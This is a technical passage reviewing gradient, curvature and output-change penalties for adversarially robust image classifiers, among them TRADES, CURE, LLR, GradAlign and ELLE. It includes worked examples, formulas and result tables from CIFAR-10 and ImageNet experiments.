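Araujo also measured how sensitive the trained CIFAR-10 networks were around test images, using the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of each score's slope with respect to each pixel. In a network without adversarial training, the penalty removed most of the very high values but raised the median, so lowering a global bound did not make the network less sensitive at a typical image.

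Neither the paper's robustness tables nor the corresponding section of Araujo's thesis includes AutoAttack. There is some reason to expect the results to hold up under it. The penalty acts on the weights rather than on slopes at the training images, smaller norms make the huge scores that defeat cross-entropy attacks less likely, and the C&W attack works on differences between scores. For plain PGD training, accuracy under the full AutoAttack was less than a point lower than under its cross-entropy attack alone. But the gain is only 3.1 points, so a small error could erase much of it.

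Robust overfitting is a more serious doubt. The networks trained for 200 epochs, with learning-rate cuts after epochs 60, 120 and 160, and Araujo and colleagues don't mention early stopping when describing the CIFAR training. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the best checkpoint of plain PGD training beat the last one by 8.2 points, more than twice the Toeplitz penalty's gain against PGD.

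## Penalising how steeply the loss changes with the input

Some regularisers directly penalise how steeply the loss rises around each training image, instead of limiting the weights. Adversarial training already has a similar effect, because when the perturbation budget is small enough, the worst-case loss depends almost entirely on the clean loss and this slope.

### The slope and the worst loss

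Write L(x) for the loss at an image x. For a small perturbation δ the loss is close to linear, so L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇L(x). An ℓ∞ attacker does best by moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its gradient, and a pixel with gradient g then adds ε|g| to the loss. Summing over the pixels gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)\;\approx\; L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla L(x)\|_1$$

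where the ℓ1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. For any other norm on the perturbation, the formula uses the dual norm of the gradient, which is the largest rise in the loss per unit of budget. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

Suppose an image has three pixels and the gradient of the loss with respect to them is (2, −1, 2). With ε = 0.1, the ℓ∞ attacker adds (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and raises the loss by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. An ℓ2 attacker with the same ε is limited to a perturbation of length 0.1. Its best choice is to follow the gradient, adding about (0.067, −0.033, 0.067), which raises the loss by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

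The difference between the norms grows with the size of the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, one for each colour of each pixel. If the loss has a slope of 0.01 with respect to every value, the gradient's ℓ2 norm is 0.55 but its ℓ1 norm is about 31, and a perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can raise the loss by almost 1.

FGSM computes the best ℓ∞ perturbation under this approximation. Training on FGSM examples therefore amounts to minimising the clean loss plus ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) prove in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* that the two objectives differ only by terms of order ε².

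The terms that a linear approximation of the loss omits can be large. With two classes, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is the slope of the margin multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. Suppose the margin is 4.6, so that the correct class has a probability of 99% and the loss is 0.01. The loss is then a hundredth as steep as the margin. If an attack can reduce the margin by 6, the linear approximation gives a loss of 0.07, but the actual loss is 1.62 and the network misclassifies the image. This error can occur even if the scores are linear in the input, because the cross-entropy itself is curved. A network can therefore reduce its gradient penalty just by becoming more confident, without moving any image further from the decision boundary.

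Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, make the omitted part explicit. They write ω(ε) for the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation within the budget, and ℓ₀ for a loss below which the prediction is always correct. No perturbation smaller than ε can then fool the network at x if

$$\frac{\ell_0-L(x)-\omega(\varepsilon)}{\|\nabla L(x)\|_*}\;\ge\;\varepsilon$$

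with ‖·‖_* for the dual norm. A small gradient therefore guarantees nothing unless the clean loss is low and the loss surface doesn't bend much. Finlay and Oberman can only estimate ω by sampling, so in practice the bound is a heuristic. Penalties on curvature, the subject of the next section, act on ω directly.

### Average and largest gradients

Gradient penalties are older than adversarial examples. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trace their squared-gradient penalty to a 1992 method by Drucker and LeCun. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi use two terms, one for the average gradient and one for the largest:

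$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x)\big]+\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla L(x)\|_*\big]+\lambda\,\max_x\|\nabla L(x)\|_*$$

The average-gradient term is called total variation, after an image-denoising technique, and is implemented as one-step adversarial training. The largest-gradient term is a Lipschitz penalty, since the Lipschitz constant of the loss equals its largest gradient norm over all inputs. During training, however, the maximum is taken only over the images in the current batch.

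The largest gradient measured on the data is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, whereas the product of layer norms is an upper bound. The two can differ by many orders of magnitude. For the networks in Finlay and colleagues' experiments, the product lay between 10¹² and 10²³, while the steepest slope they measured in the outputs of an undefended network on test images was 13.7. The lower bound is no more reliable as an estimate. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, warn that the largest gradient on the training data can grossly underestimate the constant.

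To reduce a gradient penalty, the training algorithm has to know how the gradient with respect to the pixels depends on the weights. Double backpropagation, Drucker and LeCun's method, computes the pixel gradient in one backward pass and then differentiates that whole computation with respect to the weights. Finite differences avoid the nested derivative:

$$\|\nabla L(x)\|_*\approx\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}$$

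Here d is the direction of steepest rise for the chosen norm, and h is a small step such as 0.001. In the three-pixel example with the ℓ2 norm, d is (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). A step of 0.001 along d raises the loss from 1 to 1.003, and dividing the increase by h gives the correct gradient norm of 3. The algorithm treats d as a constant, so two ordinary backward passes are enough. According to *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), an earlier method called DataGrad used a similar shortcut, penalising the change in loss between an image and its adversarial version.

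Finlay and Oberman found that finite differences were about 50% faster than double backpropagation on CIFAR-10 networks. They also point out that the approximation error comes from the curvature of the loss between x and x + hd, so penalising the finite difference has the added benefit of discouraging some of the curvature that an exact gradient penalty ignores.

### What the 2018 experiments found

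Finlay and colleagues tested combinations of one-step training, the largest-gradient term and an extra layer just before the softmax. The extra layer normalises each score s and replaces it with t·tanh(s/t), which confines it between −t and t, where t is a learned number. These are the errors of a 34-layer ResNeXt on CIFAR-10 under PGD, in per cent, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Training | Clean | ℓ2 0.1 | ℓ2 1.5 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
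|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.07 | 53.98 | 100 | 100 |
| Largest-gradient term | 4.28 | 19.13 | 100 | 99.96 |
| One-step training | 3.58 | 13.54 | 99.92 | 98.34 |
| One-step training + largest-gradient term | 4.13 | 12.52 | 99.89 | 98.10 |
| Tanh layer | 4.05 | 23.97 | 87.75 | 73.33 |
| Tanh layer + largest-gradient term | 4.18 | 19.64 | 78.42 | 72.46 |
| Tanh layer + one-step training | 3.80 | 12.71 | 87.19 | 62.44 |
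| Tanh layer + both | 4.08 | 12.12 | 78.59 | 63.82 |

The penalties work well against tiny perturbations and barely reduce clean accuracy. At the standard ℓ∞ budget, their best error is 62.4%, which is worse than the 54.2% from Mądry and colleagues' seven-step PGD training. Finlay and colleagues attribute the 62.4% to a network with the Lipschitz term, but their full results list it for the network without that term. Adding the term raised the error slightly, to 63.8%.

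At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, the largest-gradient term lowers the error by about nine points if the tanh layer is present. Adding one-step training to it changes almost nothing (78.42% without, 78.59% with), probably because the training perturbations were so small. They had an ℓ2 length of 0.01, which is about a twentieth of a brightness level per value if spread evenly over the image. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 has a length of 1.74, or 174 times as much, and the linear approximation is of little use at that distance. Mądry and colleagues trained with full-size perturbations, so the comparison with their method involves a difference in perturbation size as well as in the number of steps (one against seven).

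The tanh layer may make the models look more robust than they are. Without it, every error at the two larger budgets is at least 98%. The tanh function is increasing, so it can't change which normalised score is highest, but it is nearly flat for large scores and can therefore leave an attack with very small gradients. Finlay and colleagues ran seven attacks, including the gradient-free Boundary attack, and PGD was the strongest on every model. This is some evidence against gradient masking, although they ran the Boundary attack on only 1,000 images, for 5,000 iterations. Finlay, Calder and colleagues left the layer out and trained with ten times the perturbation length, and their lowest error at ℓ∞ 8/255 was 91.6%.

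Their measurements also cast doubt on the largest-gradient term. Adding it to one-step training cut the largest loss gradient on the test images from 32.1 to 4.1, but the average gradient fell only from 0.59 to 0.55, and the error at ℓ2 0.1 fell by only one point. Most images have gradients far below the largest, so reducing the largest does little for them.

The theoretical case for the Lipschitz term concerns generalisation. Finlay, Calder and colleagues prove that networks trained with a penalty on the true Lipschitz constant converge to a fixed solution as the training set grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of layers. But the rate is extremely slow. If the images vary in 20 independent ways, halving the error bound takes about four million times as much data. The proof also assumes a modified cross-entropy and uses the true Lipschitz constant, which the maximum over a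 batch only approximates.

### A stronger version of the gradient penalty

In 2019 Finlay and Oberman dropped both the largest-gradient term and the tanh layer. They penalised the average squared gradient norm instead, with weight λ/2, and for ℓ∞ attacks they used the ℓ1 norm. The squared norm arises if the attacker pays a cost that grows with the square of the perturbation's size, in place of a fixed limit. They attacked 1,000 images with PGD, Carlini–Wagner, the Boundary attack and another non-local attack, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The errors on CIFAR-10 are again in per cent:

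| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36 | 70.82 | 98.94 | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45 | 24.92 | 70.41 | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02 | 18.47 | 58.69 | 5.2 |
| Seven-step PGD, budget 2/255 | 6.17 | 16.80 | 53.90 | 10.8 |
| Seven-step PGD, budget 8/255 | 16.33 | 22.86 | 46.02 | 12.1 |

Under attack at 8/255, the gradient penalty's error is 12.7 points higher than that of PGD training at the same budget, though its clean error is 7.3 points lower. PGD training at the smaller budget of 2/255 is a better comparison, and it beats the gradient penalty on clean images and at both attack budgets. The penalty's remaining advantage is that it takes less than half as long to train. On ImageNet, it raised training time from 20 to 34 hours and lowered the top-5 error at 2/255 from 90% to 53%, but the error at 8/255 was still 96%.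 Finlay and Oberman lacked the computing time to train an ImageNet network with multi-step PGD for comparison.

These results are much better than those of an earlier gradient penalty by Ross and Doshi-Velez. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) implemented that method on CIFAR-10 and measured 0% robust accuracy under PGD-20. The trained network's clean accuracy was 95.34%, about the same as an ordinary network's, so the penalty's weight may have been too small to have much effect.

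### Deep Defense: penalising short distances to the boundary

A steep loss does no harm if the decision boundary, where the prediction changes, is far from the input. *Deep Defense* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2018) therefore penalises short distances to the boundary. It estimates the distance with DeepFool, an attack that treats the gap between two scores as linear and jumps to the point where it would reach zero. If the gap is 1.2 and its gradient has length 4, the jump has length 1.2/4 = 0.3. DeepFool repeats this from the new point until the prediction changes. Like the safe radius, this distance doesn't change if the network's scores are rescaled.

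With Δ for the DeepFool perturbation, the penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_{\text{correct}}\exp\left(-c\,\frac{\|\Delta_k\|_2}{\|x_k\|_2}\right)+\lambda\sum_{\text{wrong}}\exp\left(d\,\frac{\|\Delta_k\|_2}{\|x_k\|_2}\right)$$

The exponential concentrates training on vulnerable images. With c = 25, the usual setting on CIFAR-10, an image whose distance to the decision boundary is 2% of its own norm contributes 0.61 to the sum, and one at 20% contributes 0.007. The penalty also pushes the closer image away from the boundary 90 times as hard. Yan and colleagues first tried a linear penalty, but images that were already robust dominated it. For images that the network misclassifies, the penalty has the opposite sign, because a nearby boundary makes the mistake easier to correct.

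PGD adversarial training treats the perturbation as fixed when it updates the weights. Deep Defense instead differentiates through the attack, which it builds as a chain of extra layers that share the classifier's weights. The update can then account for how changing the weights would change the attack.

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks and compared the method with Parseval training and with training on DeepFool examples. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 are in per cent, with a PGD budget of 0.01:

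| Method | Small convolutional network, clean | Same, PGD | Network-in-network, clean | Same, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.74 | 21.34 | 89.64 | 34.41 |
| Parseval | 80.48 | 27.91 | 88.20 | 36.59 |
| DeepFool examples | 80.65 | 27.08 | 89.87 | 45.51 |
| Deep Defense | 81.70 | 45.05 | 89.96 | 51.07 |

Clean accuracy also improved, which is unusual. On ImageNet, the average DeepFool distance grew by about half for both AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet, and clean accuracy again rose slightly. But the PGD budget on CIFAR-10 was small, about a third of 8/255 for pixel values from 0 to 1. The DeepFool examples came from a fixed set that was not updated during training, which makes for a weak baseline. Without a comparison against PGD adversarial training at the usual budget, it's hard to tell whether Deep Defense would be competitive there.

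### TRADES: penalising the change in output

Zhang and colleagues split the errors under attack into two groups. Some images are wrong before the attack, and others are right but lie within ε of the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a loss term for each group:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)\right]$$

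Here f(x) is the vector of class probabilities, and β sets the weight of the robustness term. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical. Suppose a network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one. The clean loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, so the total is about 1.46 with β = 6. If the network had given the correct class 0.2 on both images, the divergence would be zero and only the clean loss would penalise the error. The robustness term doesn't use the label, so it can also train on unlabelled images.

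The robustness term acts as a local Lipschitz penalty. Pinsker's inequality limits the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities to the square root of twice the divergence. In the example, this limit is 0.67 and the actual sum is 0.6. If the divergence stays below k everywhere within distance ε of the input, the probabilities' total absolute change there is at most √(2k).

TRADES is slightly looser than a cap on the local Lipschitz constant, because it limits the total change within the region but allows a sharp rise close to the image followed by a plateau. Still, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found TRADES among the methods that produced the smoothest networks.

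Unlike a gradient penalty, the divergence compares outputs at points up to ε apart, so it accounts for the network's nonlinearity between them. Computing it requires a full multi-step attack at every update. That attack needs a random start because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image. Zhang and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 and then take ten steps.

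On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, TRADES with β = 6 reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% under PGD-20. Mądry and colleagues' model scored 87.30% and 47.04% in the same test. TRADES with β = 1 beat that model on both measures, at 88.64% and 49.14%. Running the attack for 1,000 steps lowered accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, in which attackers saw only the predicted labels.

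Much of the 9.6-point gain at β = 6 may come from when training stopped. The best checkpoint from Rice and colleagues' plain PGD training reached 56.8% robust accuracy, about the same as the β = 6 model, though the tests differ in detail.

Gradient masking is a further risk. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network repeatedly on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed. One normal run had 24.4% robust accuracy under PGD-10 and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another run scored higher under PGD-10 (28.7%) but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. The gradient-free Square Attack alone reduced its accuracy to 12.2%, a clear sign of masking.

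With a batch size of 256, Li and colleagues saw this in all ten runs at β = 1, seven of ten at β = 3 and none at β = 6. On CIFAR-10 it occurred in one of six runs at β = 1 and never at the higher values, so it probably did not affect the CIFAR-10 result at β = 6. They suspect that the network learns to defeat the attack used in training. In some epochs it even classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. To correct the problem, they monitor how well the attack converges and, when it fails to converge, add random noise to the images in the next ten batches. This raised average AutoAttack accuracy in the affected runs from 12.9% to 20.0%, level with normal runs.

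### SMART: the same penalty for language models

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, apply almost the same penalty when fine-tuning language models, that is, when adapting a model trained on general text to a specific task. An attacker can't change a word by a small fraction, so they perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model:

$$R_s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\tilde{x}_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\tilde{x}_i)\|f(x_i)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_i)\|f(\tilde{x}_i)\big)\Big]$$

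SMART describes its first component as measuring the model's local Lipschitz continuity. The search for the worst-case perturbation takes a single gradient step, and ε is only 0.00001. A second component keeps each update from moving the model's outputs too far from their recent values. Both are meant to prevent overfitting when a task has few examples.

On the development sets of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, SMART raised the accuracy of the RoBERTa model from 90.2% to 91.1% on MNLI and from 86.6% to 92.0% on RTE. Fine-tuning with PGD adversarial training reached 90.5% on MNLI and 87.4% on RTE. In both tasks, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, but MNLI has 393,000 training examples and RTE only 2,500.

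The smoothness penalty's contribution to this gain depends on the task. With the smaller BERT model, SMART improved MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 85.6%, but removing the penalty lowered it to 84.8%, eliminating most of the gain. On RTE, SMART raised accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%, and accuracy was still 70.8% without the penalty. Removing the limit on updates instead left it at 71.2%, so either component alone gave nearly the full benefit.

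These accuracies are all on ordinary text. To test robustness, Jiang and colleagues used ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool earlier language models. Test accuracy rose from 51.9% to 56.9%. Those writers were not attacking the SMART model, so the test is easier than a PGD attack on it would be.

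## Penalising curvature so that attacks see a nearly linear loss

A small loss gradient at the training image doesn't limit the loss elsewhere in the region the attacker can reach. Suppose the attacker may move a single input value by up to 0.1 in either direction. The loss rises with a slope of 0.1 to the right, while to the left it falls with the same slope for the first 0.02 and then climbs with a slope of 20. A one-step attack follows the gradient at the image to the right end and raises the loss by 0.01. The worst point is the left end, where the loss is 1.6 higher than at the image. PGD with a random start reaches that point only from the 40% of starting points that lie beyond the bend. A gradient penalty misses the steep climb because it measures only the slope at the image, which is 0.1.

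Curvature penalties limit how fast the gradient itself changes. They apply the idea of a Lipschitz constant to the gradient instead of the loss. If β is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, then

$$\|\nabla L(x)-\nabla L(x')\|_2\le\beta\,\|x-x'\|_2\quad\Rightarrow\quad L(x+\delta)\le L(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla L(x)+\frac{\beta}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2$$

The last term limits ω, the part of the loss that the linear approximation leaves out. In the example above, the slope changes abruptly at a single point, so no finite β exists.

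For a smooth loss in one dimension, β is the largest absolute value of the second derivative. Suppose the slope at the image is 1 and the network makes a mistake once the loss has risen by 0.5. If the loss is a straight line, the attacker must move the input by 0.5. With a second derivative of 8, a move of 0.25 is enough, because 0.25 + ½ × 8 × 0.25² = 0.5. With a second derivative of 48, the distance shrinks to 0.125, even though the slope at the image is still 1.

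### CURE: comparing the gradient at two points

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, extend this calculation to many dimensions. They use the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixels, whose eigenvalues give the curvature along particular directions. Let g be the gradient, c the rise in loss that causes a mistake, ν the largest eigenvalue and u its direction. If the loss is quadratic around the image, the smallest successful perturbation r* satisfies

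$$\rho\big(\|g\|_2\big)\;\le\;\|r^*\|_2\;\le\;\rho\big(|g\cdot u|\big),\qquad \rho(s)=\frac{\sqrt{s^2+2c\nu}-s}{\nu}$$

Both bounds shrink as the curvature ν grows, and they coincide when the gradient points along u. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between the gradient and u averaged 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples. Two random directions would have a cosine of about 0.02.

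The fine-tuning also greatly reduced the curvature, and weak attacks became almost as effective as strong ones. At a budget of 4/255, the ordinary network's accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD-20. The fine-tuned network's was 61.0% and 56.9%. To find out whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained for low curvature directly. Their method, CURE (curvature regularisation), adds this penalty to the clean loss:

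$$R=\big\|\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)\big\|_2^2,\qquad z=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x))\|_2}$$

CURE penalises curvature only along the gradient direction, because covering every direction would require many gradient computations per image. Only a few eigenvalues are large, and the gradient tends to point in a direction of high curvature. A finite step of length h measures how much the slope changes between the linear pieces of a ReLU network's scores, whose exact second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. CURE fine-tunes an ordinary network for 20 epochs and raises h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five, which is a small curriculum.

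The penalty takes two backward passes to compute, compared with about ten for a strong attack. Training with the penalty takes more computation than those two passes, because the weight update also has to differentiate through the gradients.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CURE reached 36.3% robust accuracy under PGD-20 with an 18-layer ResNet and 41.4% with a wide ResNet. PGD adversarial training reached 43.7% and 45.8% on the same networks. Low curvature therefore brings most of the robustness of adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings explain the remaining gap.

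They tested the wide network for gradient masking. Running PGD for 40 or 100 steps lowered its accuracy only to 41.1%. Accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA, which estimates gradients from the outputs at random nearby points, so an attack that didn't use the network's actual gradients was no stronger than PGD.

### LLR: searching for the worst departure from linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, look for the perturbation at which the linear approximation fails most:

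$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla L(x)\big|$$

They first measured γ in networks trained with different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10 and robust accuracy was 0%. With four steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was 45.9%. Sixteen steps added only another 0.2 points.

No perturbation within the budget can change the loss by more than |δ·∇L(x)| + γ. Local linearity regularisation (LLR) penalises both parts:

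$$L(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,\big|\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}\cdot\nabla L(x)\big|$$

Here δ_LLR is the perturbation that attains the maximum in γ. Qin and colleagues also show that, under an approximation, a small γ makes the second part small too, provided the network gives the correct class a reasonable probability. Penalising γ alone produced robust networks, but the extra term raised robust accuracy from 49.4% to 51.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.3% to 47.0% on ImageNet.

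Finding δ_LLR requires its own attack, so LLR saves time only if that attack is short. On ImageNet the attack needed two steps, compared with 30 for PGD adversarial training, and training on 128 specialised processors took 7 hours instead of 36. Robust accuracy at 4/255 was 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for PGD training, although the test covered only 1,000 images. But at 16/255 LLR needed ten steps, its robust accuracy was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for PGD training, and its clean accuracy was 12.9 points lower.

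The best CIFAR-10 networks used 10 or 15 steps, so there was little or no saving on that dataset. With two steps and only the γ term, LLR reached 44.5%, while two-step PGD training ended at 0%. With one step, LLR reached 1.6%. LLR also raises the budget gradually over the first 15 epochs on CIFAR-10 and the first 20 on ImageNet.

Qin and colleagues measured LLR's reported 52.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an unusually strong attack they call Multi-Targeted. It targets each wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 random restarts, and optimises the gap between class scores instead of the cross-entropy. Whether LLR beats PGD training on the same network depends on the attack. PGD training is more accurate under a 20-step attack, at 57.9% to LLR's 56.4%, but LLR is more accurate under Multi-Targeted, at 52.8% to 49.8%.

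They argue against masking by showing that LLR's accuracy fell by only 2.2 points as they strengthened the attack, compared with 5.6 for PGD training. Their plots also show that the loss around an image was smooth after LLR training with one or two steps, but jagged after PGD training with the same number. The attacks all rely on gradients, so they would not have exposed a network whose gradients were useless throughout.

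### CURE and LLR under AutoAttack

AutoAttack supplies the missing gradient-free test. These are Croce and Hein's results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent:

| Model | Clean | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, 18-layer ResNet | 80.41 | 36.3 | 33.70 |
| CURE, wide network | 83.11 | 41.4 | 38.50 |
| LLR | 86.28 | 52.81 | 52.84 |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 |
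| PGD training (Rice and colleagues) | 85.34 | 58 | 53.42 |

AutoAttack lowers CURE's reported accuracies by 2.6 and 2.9 points, about as much as for Mądry and colleagues' network, so CURE's original evaluation was no more misleading than theirs. LLR is the only one of the 49 models whose reported accuracy AutoAttack did not lower. Its original evaluation had already used an attack that needs more computation than AutoAttack. The gradient-free Square Attack left LLR at 60.0% and the wide CURE network at 47.7%, well above their accuracies under the gradient-based attacks, which is evidence against serious gradient masking in either network.

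A curvature penalty counters one common kind of masking, in which a jagged loss surface misdirects the attack. It does not prevent the masking caused by very large scores, because the loss is then practically zero at every point the penalty compares, so there is no curvature to penalise.

Rice and colleagues' network, trained with ordinary PGD and early stopping, was slightly more robust under AutoAttack than the LLR network, although differences between the networks may account for the gap. LLR's clearer advantage is the time it saves on ImageNet.

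### How single-step training collapses

Curvature matters most when training uses a single attack step, because the attack cannot correct its direction. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained an 18-layer ResNet with FGSM for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, using a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tracked the cosine between the loss gradients at an image and at a random point within that budget. A cosine of 1 means both gradients point the same way, as they would if the loss were linear.

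At the start, this gradient alignment was about 0.85, so a single full step landed close to the worst point. For about the first 20 epochs, the average loss under PGD was at most 5% higher than under FGSM, and the network became moderately robust. But FGSM training lowers the loss only at the point that one step reaches. A network can achieve this by becoming robust throughout the region, or by bending the loss surface so that a step along the gradient at the image lands on a harmless point.

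The bending happened at around epoch 23. Within one epoch, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, and accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero. After this collapse, known as catastrophic overfitting, FGSM produced examples that the network classified easily, so the training loss no longer penalised its vulnerability.

The collapse does not require a deep network, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it with a single convolutional layer of four filters, trained at 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. Its output on clean images was mostly negative, so the ReLU set it to zero. A little noise pushed nearly half of its outputs above zero and activated parts of the network that had contributed nothing to the gradient at the clean image. Deleting this filter raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71,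 its level before the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the problem to individual filters in deep networks.

*Fast is better than free* proposed a random start as a remedy, on the theory that it makes the training examples more diverse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was again zero at 10/255. Their simpler explanation for the benefit is that the random start shortens the perturbations, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. With the recommended step of 1.25ε and a budget of 8/255, the random start and the projection reduce the average perturbation to the equivalent of about 7/255 per pixel.

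FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% it reached with a random start. Both runs stopped early. Perturbation diversity also made no difference to ten-step PGD training, which was just as robust when every training perturbation changed each pixel by the full budget.

A second attack step does not reliably prevent the collapse. Qin and colleagues' two-step PGD training failed at a perturbation budget of 8/255. With a different training scheme, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a robust network using two attack steps at that budget, but their two-step training failed at larger budgets.

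### GradAlign: keeping the gradients parallel

GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, adds a penalty on misalignment to FGSM training:

$$R=\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla L(x),\,\nabla L(x+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

The random perturbation η is uniform within the budget. If the gradient is (2, −1, 2) at the image and (6, −3, 6) at the random point, the penalty is zero, because only the length has changed. If the second gradient is (2, 1, 2), the cosine is 7/9 and the penalty is 0.22. GradAlign is therefore looser than a limit on β, which also restricts changes in length. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so only the gradient's direction affects the attack. A network can't reduce GradAlign's penalty by shrinking all its gradients, as it can with CURE.

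GradAlign prevented the collapse at every budget tested, up to 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs. Training beyond 30 epochs still lowered robust test accuracy slightly, which suggests that robust overfitting is a separate problem from the collapse. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so GradAlign was not needed to prevent it there.

To guard against masking, Andriushchenko and Flammarion attacked 1,000 test images with 50-step PGD and ten restarts, and also ran AutoAttack. They trained in half precision but attacked in single precision, because rounding errors in the gradients can make a network look more robust than it is.

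The main drawback is double backpropagation, which made training take about three times as long as with FGSM alone. The penalty's weight also needs tuning. The best values at 8/255 and 16/255 were 0.2 and 2.0 on CIFAR-10, and 2.5 and 4.0 on SVHN. These values were chosen on the test sets, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

According to *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021), high local linearity may be sufficient to avoid the collapse but isn't necessary. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022), Niu, Zhang and colleagues simplified GradAlign by aligning the network's scores instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. They then removed the alignment and kept only the noise on the images, which also prevented the collapse.

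### ELLE: measuring curvature without second derivatives

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoid double backpropagation by comparing losses instead of gradients. Their method, ELLE, draws two random points x_a and x_b within the budget and a random point x_c on the line between them. If the loss is linear, its value at x_c is the weighted average of the values at the two ends. The penalty is the squared difference:

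$$R=\Big|L(x_c)-(1-\alpha)L(x_a)-\alpha L(x_b)\Big|^2,\qquad x_c=(1-\alpha)x_a+\alpha x_b$$

Computing the penalty takes three forward passes, and the weight update needs only ordinary backpropagation. In a one-dimensional example, x_a and x_b lie 0.1 to either side of the image, and x_c lies midway between them. If the second derivative is 8, the loss at x_c is 0.04 below the average of the losses at the ends, and squaring this difference gives a penalty of 0.0016. If the second derivative is 48, the difference is 0.24 and the penalty is 0.058, which is 36 times as large.

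Squaring makes the penalty tiny when the loss is nearly linear and large when it bends sharply, so the weight is hard to choose. *SORA* (2026), a paper on another single-step method, gives ELLE's recommended weight on CIFAR-10 as 1,000 and notes that an excessive value can cause numerical overflow in the network's weights. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also developed ELLE-A, which adapts the weight during training, and found that this helped greatly at large budgets. ELLE can still be unstable. In Pan and Yao's *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), its AutoAttack accuracy averaged 32.46% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, compared with a steady 47.99% for GradAlign.

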